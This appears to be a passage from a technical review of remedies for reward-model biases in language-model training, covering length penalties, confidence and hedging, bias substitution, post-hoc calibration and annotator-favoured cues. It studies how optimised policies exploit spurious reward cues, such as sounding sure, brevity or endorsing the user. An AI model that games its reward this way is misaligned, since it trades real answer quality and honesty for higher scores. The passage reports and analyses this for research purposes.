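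The harm is clear, but its cause is less clear. Hedges add length, so a length penalty also discourages hedging, which this reward model already scored low. Those low scores can't alone explain the rise in confidence, since confidence did not rise without the penalty. The large fall in accuracy may also have a separate cause, such as answers being too short for the model to work through the problem. Repeating the experiment after removing the hedging direction from the reward model would show how much of the rise in confidence depends on the reward for sounding sure.

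The penalty also only roughly approximates removing a bias. At λ = 8, an answer loses eight points for every 100 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues fixed this figure in advance instead of matching it to how much the reward model's score changes with length, so much of the effect may come from rewarding brevity. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, with four seeds for each setting.

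Other correlations could cause similar problems. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty would therefore tend to favour endorsement on such prompts, although sycophancy did not rise in the training experiment.

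### What scores on a fixed test set cannot show

Most remedies are tested on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues show that such a test cannot reveal whether a remedy removed a bias or only moved it elsewhere. In their construction, answers have three properties, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the reward model's score is the sum of all three, and the remedy removes length from the sum. Across the test answers, the three properties are independent and normally distributed.

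They then consider four starting models whose answers have the same averages and variances as the test answers, but different correlations between the properties. By the covariance formula given earlier, which is exact here, deleting length from the reward changes the policy's average quality by

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{length},\ \text{quality})$$

and its average confidence by the same expression with confidence in place of quality. In the table, δ is a small positive number.

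| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Quality rises, but confidence shifts |
| 1/2 | δ | −1/(2β) | −δ/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

The test answers, reward model and remedy are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from the test answers is also the same, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality.

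Confidence falls in the case labelled bias substitution, which still qualifies because the definition counts a shift in either direction. If the sign of the correlation between confidence and length is reversed, confidence rises and the proof still holds. One would expect a negative correlation if hedges make answers longer. The formula also shows that another cue doesn't always take over, since deleting length from the reward leaves confidence unchanged if the two are uncorrelated in the starting model's answers.

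Another cue is more likely to take over when developers retrain the reward model without the original one. Suppose the worked example had a third signal, such as the number of citations, which also equals substance plus independent noise of variance one. The best score would give each signal a weight of 1/4. Without length, the remaining two would get 1/3 each, so an unnecessary citation would earn a third more reward than before.

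The theorem shows that the four outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs. It applies only when the test answers come from a different distribution than the starting model's. If they come from the starting model and β is known, a tester can estimate what the optimised policy will do by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). This estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy often writes answers that the starting model almost never writes, because the sample will contain hardly any of them.

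*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length by estimating how reward varies with it and subtracting the estimate. It reports better length-corrected win rates in all four combinations of language model and reward model tested. Lamparth and colleagues tried the method on five reward models with best-of-N. Across all answers, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four newer reward models ended up penalising length on general instructions, three of them more strongly than they had responded to it before. Win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points in one case.

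Lamparth and colleagues prove that comparing policies optimised with and without a remedy is enough to certify it, if the comparison measures true quality and every other cue of concern. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with starting models from two different families. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found no complete report of this kind for any of them. Five remedies lowered quality in at least one setting, including Fein and colleagues' method, which Lamparth helped to develop. Twelve others improved policies, but their effects on the other cues were not reported. Policy quality was not measured for the remaining 13. Even a complete report would cover only the cues on its list, and it would still need a trustworthy measure of quality, which the reward model was meant to provide.

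### When the labels themselves favour the cue

The prediction about cleaned data has held up best of the three, mainly because of the evidence from the planted phrase. Accuracy does fall, as predicted, when a method removes length completely, but discarded data and overcorrection make the loss look larger than it is. The support for takeover consists of a plausible mechanism and a single training experiment, whose result could have other explanations.

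These remedies are easier to judge for proxy cues, where annotators and developers want the same thing. In the version of the worked example where annotators value padding half as much as substance, a developer could make the reward model ignore length.

| | Agreement with annotators | Agreement with substance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, length included | 91.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary answers, length ignored | 71.8% | 75.0% |
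| Answers with padding variance 9, length included | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| Answers with padding variance 9, length ignored | 62.8% | 75.0% |

On the padded answers, removing length as a cue improves the reward model's agreement with substance by 12.5 points but sharply reduces its agreement with the annotators' labels. Collecting more labels from the same people, or testing on the policy's own answers, would only strengthen the case for putting length back.

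Correcting for a cue that raters favour therefore requires a standard that doesn't come from their labels. Facts can sometimes supply that standard, as when annotators see a verified answer before they choose. In other cases the developer has to overrule the annotators, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed labels that favoured unsafe answers over refusals. Bharadwaj and colleagues made a similar decision when they treated structure as a bias. The rise in disagreement with people is a failure only if people are right to prefer lists.
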